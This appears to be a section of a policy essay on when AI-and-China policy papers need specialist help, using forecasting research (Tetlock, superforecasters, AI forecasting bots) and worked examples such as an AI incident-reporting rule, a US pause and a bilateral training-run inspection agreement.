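The best-known evidence on expert judgment comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected specialists' forecasts of political and economic events in a project that ran almost 20 years. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains that the participants, most of whom had doctorates, averaged 12 years' experience but barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and they did worse than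 a rule that assumed the recent past would continue. Tetlock concluded in his 2005 book that we reach "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly", a line Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*.

This finding supports brief review, but people often overstate it. The generalists who kept up with the specialists were mostly experts in other fields. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for uninformed people, did far worse. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions, so experts couldn't show that they knew the answers to easy ones.

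Specialists did better on one of two subjects in a longer-range test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
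|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average squared error (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other participants' average squared error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 15 of 66 (23%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Others' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 37 of 83 (45%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* found that nuclear specialists had a clear advantage, although they spent only about a minute on each country, and that this advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. The difference on border forecasts was not statistically significant. Specialists may have done better on nuclear forecasts because nuclear programmes depend on slow, physical things they can follow, such as enrichment plants. If so, knowledge of China's chip industry may improve forecasts more than knowledge of its leaders does. But the study included at most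 15 nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers.

Later tournaments included "superforecasters", generalists with excellent track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. On the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, but the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI, though still badly. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 25 percent, while superforecasters had given them 10 percent.

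A popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent overstates their advantage. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the consultancy Arb, found that part of the gap came from a better method of combining the amateurs' forecasts. According to the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a fair comparison left an advantage of about 10 percent, which was not statistically significant. Secret information sometimes clearly helps. American intelligence warned of an invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't put the chance above 50 percent until mid-February. In a study of 217 forecasting problems on infectious disease, experts with forecasting experience did best.

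AI systems can now supply much of this general forecasting skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A think tank that wants a second opinion on a probability can probably get one cheaply from an AI system and save its specialists' time for work that generalists can't do.

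### Supplying facts and spotting bad questions

Specialists can also supply facts and notice when a question makes no sense. Forecasting tournaments test neither skill well, because the organisers choose questions that outsiders can understand and that should have a clear answer.

Experts can supply facts, as CSET did with its estimate of Chinese AI spending. A generalist who couldn't read Chinese budget documents might have started from the mistaken figure of $70 billion. Explanations can be just as useful. During the pandemic, the British government adviser Dominic Cummings reportedly found explanations of how the virus would spread more useful than forecasts of case numbers.

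Suppose a forecasting tournament in September 2026 had included a question on whether China would restrict AI exports by the end of October. The October announcement required exporters to register immediately but only proposed the export controls, so both "yes" and "no" would be defensible. Someone who knew how Chinese ministries make rules would have written separate questions about registration, a draft and a final catalogue.

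Some evidence suggests that interviewing experts produces better questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their own estimates. Among the compared questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. That multiple is only a rough estimate because it relies on eight judges.

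McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value by how much each answer would change a forecaster's estimate, weighted by how likely that answer was. A shocking but extremely unlikely event therefore adds little to a question's value. An author can rank a policy paper's claims in much the same way.

### Experts who share one outlook

Consulting more specialists helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally accurate experts have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

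n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five experts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent experts, while two with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 1.8. The correlations are invented, but they show how two reviewers from rival camps could be more useful than five from the same one.

Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas "foxes". In his data, individual foxes were more accurate, but the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as good as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs believed in different big ideas and their errors partly cancelled out. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, applied the same reasoning to pooled forecasts, which justify more confidence when the inputs are diverse than when the forecasters already know one another's arguments.

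China specialists also form camps. The SOAS China Institute's *Europe's Fragmented China Expertise* (2025) describes frequent clashes between security-focused institutes and business-oriented analysts, so the choice of reviewer may largely determine the advice a project gets. Cambridge University Press's *A swing from fear to fantasy of China is happening again* (2026) describes how Western views have swung for centuries between treating China as a threat and celebrating it as a superior model, most recently without any fundamental change in China's politics or economy. Experts who form their views during the same swing may all be wrong in the same direction.

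Deferring to specialists is most dangerous when the risk is an unlikely disaster. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other participants put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. A panel of nuclear or China specialists who all dismiss sudden AI progress would create the same problem.

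Bringing the camps together may not produce agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views. A project does better to get separate answers from two reviewers who usually disagree, then check whether its recommendation holds under both answers.

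### Matching each claim to a person

An author can decide how much help to get before starting to write.

1. *List the claims.* Write the conclusion in one sentence, then list every claim about China or security that it needs. If the conclusion still follows without a claim, leave that claim off the list.
2. *Suppose each claim is false.* Write down what the conclusion would then be.
3. *Estimate the chance that each is false.* An author who lacks the relevant knowledge will do this badly, so it is worth paying a specialist for an hour to correct the estimates and add missing claims.
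4. *Rank the claims.* Multiply the chance that each is false by the damage it would do.
5. *Choose the help.* Start with the claims at the top.

Suppose an author is 80 percent confident in a recommendation that rests on two claims a specialist could check. The first claim has a 30 percent chance of being false, and if it is, the author's confidence would fall to 40 percent. The second has a 10 percent chance of being false, and if it is, confidence would fall to 75 percent. The expected drop is 12 points for the first claim (0.3 × 40) and half a point for the second (0.1 × 5), so the specialist should spend nearly all their time on the first.

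| Help | When it is enough | What the person does | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The claim depends on a few words or one figure | Checks the original source | One or two hours |
| Reviewer | One or two claims could change the conclusion | Comments on the outline, then the draft | 15 hours |
| Co-author | Several claims could change it, or the question itself may be wrong | Helps choose the question and the argument | Three months |
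| Full specialist | Most of the argument is about China or security practice | Leads the project | The whole project |

Different claims in one paper may need different levels of expert help. Researchers can use machine translation for some of the reading. The interviews with China researchers suggested that the level of Chinese a co-author needs depends on the research method.

### A domestic reporting rule

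A paper might recommend requiring American AI companies to report serious incidents to a federal office. Its argument would depend mostly on American law and on what happens inside those companies. The author might add that China already has a similar rule. A reader can check that claim in two hours, or the author can delete it, since the recommendation doesn't need it.

Opponents may object that the rule would make the United States lose its lead over China. Researchers should first establish how much staff time the reports would take. If they would take a few days a year, the rule can hardly affect the lead, whatever its size, and the project doesn't need a China specialist to answer the objection.

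The effect on security deserves more attention. A central file of unfixed flaws would attract foreign spies. If the office couldn't protect it, the author would have to redesign the rule, perhaps by letting companies withhold technical details until they had fixed the problem. Someone with counterintelligence experience could review this part in about five hours. At $150 an hour, the reader and the reviewer would cost a total of $1,050. The people who think brief review is enough are right about projects like this one.

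### Beijing's response to an American pause

A forecast of how Beijing would respond to an American pause needs a China specialist as co-author, because the question is too vague to answer. "Beijing" could mean the Politburo, a ministry or the companies, and "pause" could mean a voluntary halt of six months or a law with inspections. Once the authors have defined the pause, they could ask:

- Will a Chinese ministry publicly reject the pause within 30 days?
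- Will any Chinese body publish a binding limit on large training runs within 90 days?
- Will Beijing relax its limits on buying American chips within six months?
- Will a Chinese lab release a model better than the best American one within a year?

The last question depends mainly on chips, training schedules and how much Chinese labs rely on distillation, so someone who knows the industry should review it. The question about a binding limit depends on how China's top leaders make decisions. If Schneider's count is still roughly right, only about a dozen Americans outside government specialise in that, so researchers should contact one early.

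The China specialist shouldn't set the probabilities alone. The project team could give the same fact sheet to ten people, including China specialists from rival camps, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, then collect their answers separately and take the median. Former intelligence staff told Schneider that the advantage of secret information fades after three to six months, so a participant with a security clearance would help most with the earlier questions.

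Nobody can score these forecasts unless the United States pauses. The group should therefore also forecast something that can be checked either way, such as whether the next US-China AI talks produce a joint text in both languages. That would give readers some record of the group's accuracy.

The effort should also depend on how people will use the forecast. The first two steps of Amodei's pacing plan don't require China's cooperation, so a mistake about Beijing would do limited damage, and having a China expert review the work might be enough. A recommendation to pause only if China does depends mostly on the forecast, so it probably needs more than a review.

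### A bilateral inspection agreement

A paper arguing that the United States and China could inspect each other's large training runs needs the most expert help, because its argument depends on many claims all being true.

| Claim | If it is false | Who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could find a hidden run in time | A country could cheat safely | Two reviewers, one from verification engineering and one from intelligence |
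| Inspections would not reveal too many other secrets | One side would refuse them | A former arms-control negotiator, as lead author |
| The Chinese signatory could make labs and local officials admit inspectors | The signature would mean little | A specialist in Chinese policymaking, as co-author |
| The English and Chinese texts impose the same duties | Each side could accuse the other of cheating | A reader with experience of treaties |
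| Washington would admit Chinese inspectors | The agreement would fail in the United States | A reviewer who knows the Senate and the AI companies |

If each of the five claims has an 85 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 44 percent. If the negotiator redesigned the inspections and raised the chance for that claim to 95 percent, the overall chance would rise only to 50 percent. If the whole team could raise all five to 95 percent, it would reach 77 percent. Schneider's appeal for more expertise and Messingschlager's point that fluent Chinese isn't enough are most convincing for a project like this.

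At the hiring and review costs assumed earlier, three months of the co-author's time would cost $37,500 and the three reviewers $6,750, on top of the lead author's salary and a few hours of the reader's time. An organisation that can't afford this could choose a narrower question. A paper on whether a particular chip sensor would reveal a lab's training code needs an engineer and a former inspector, but hardly any knowledge of China.
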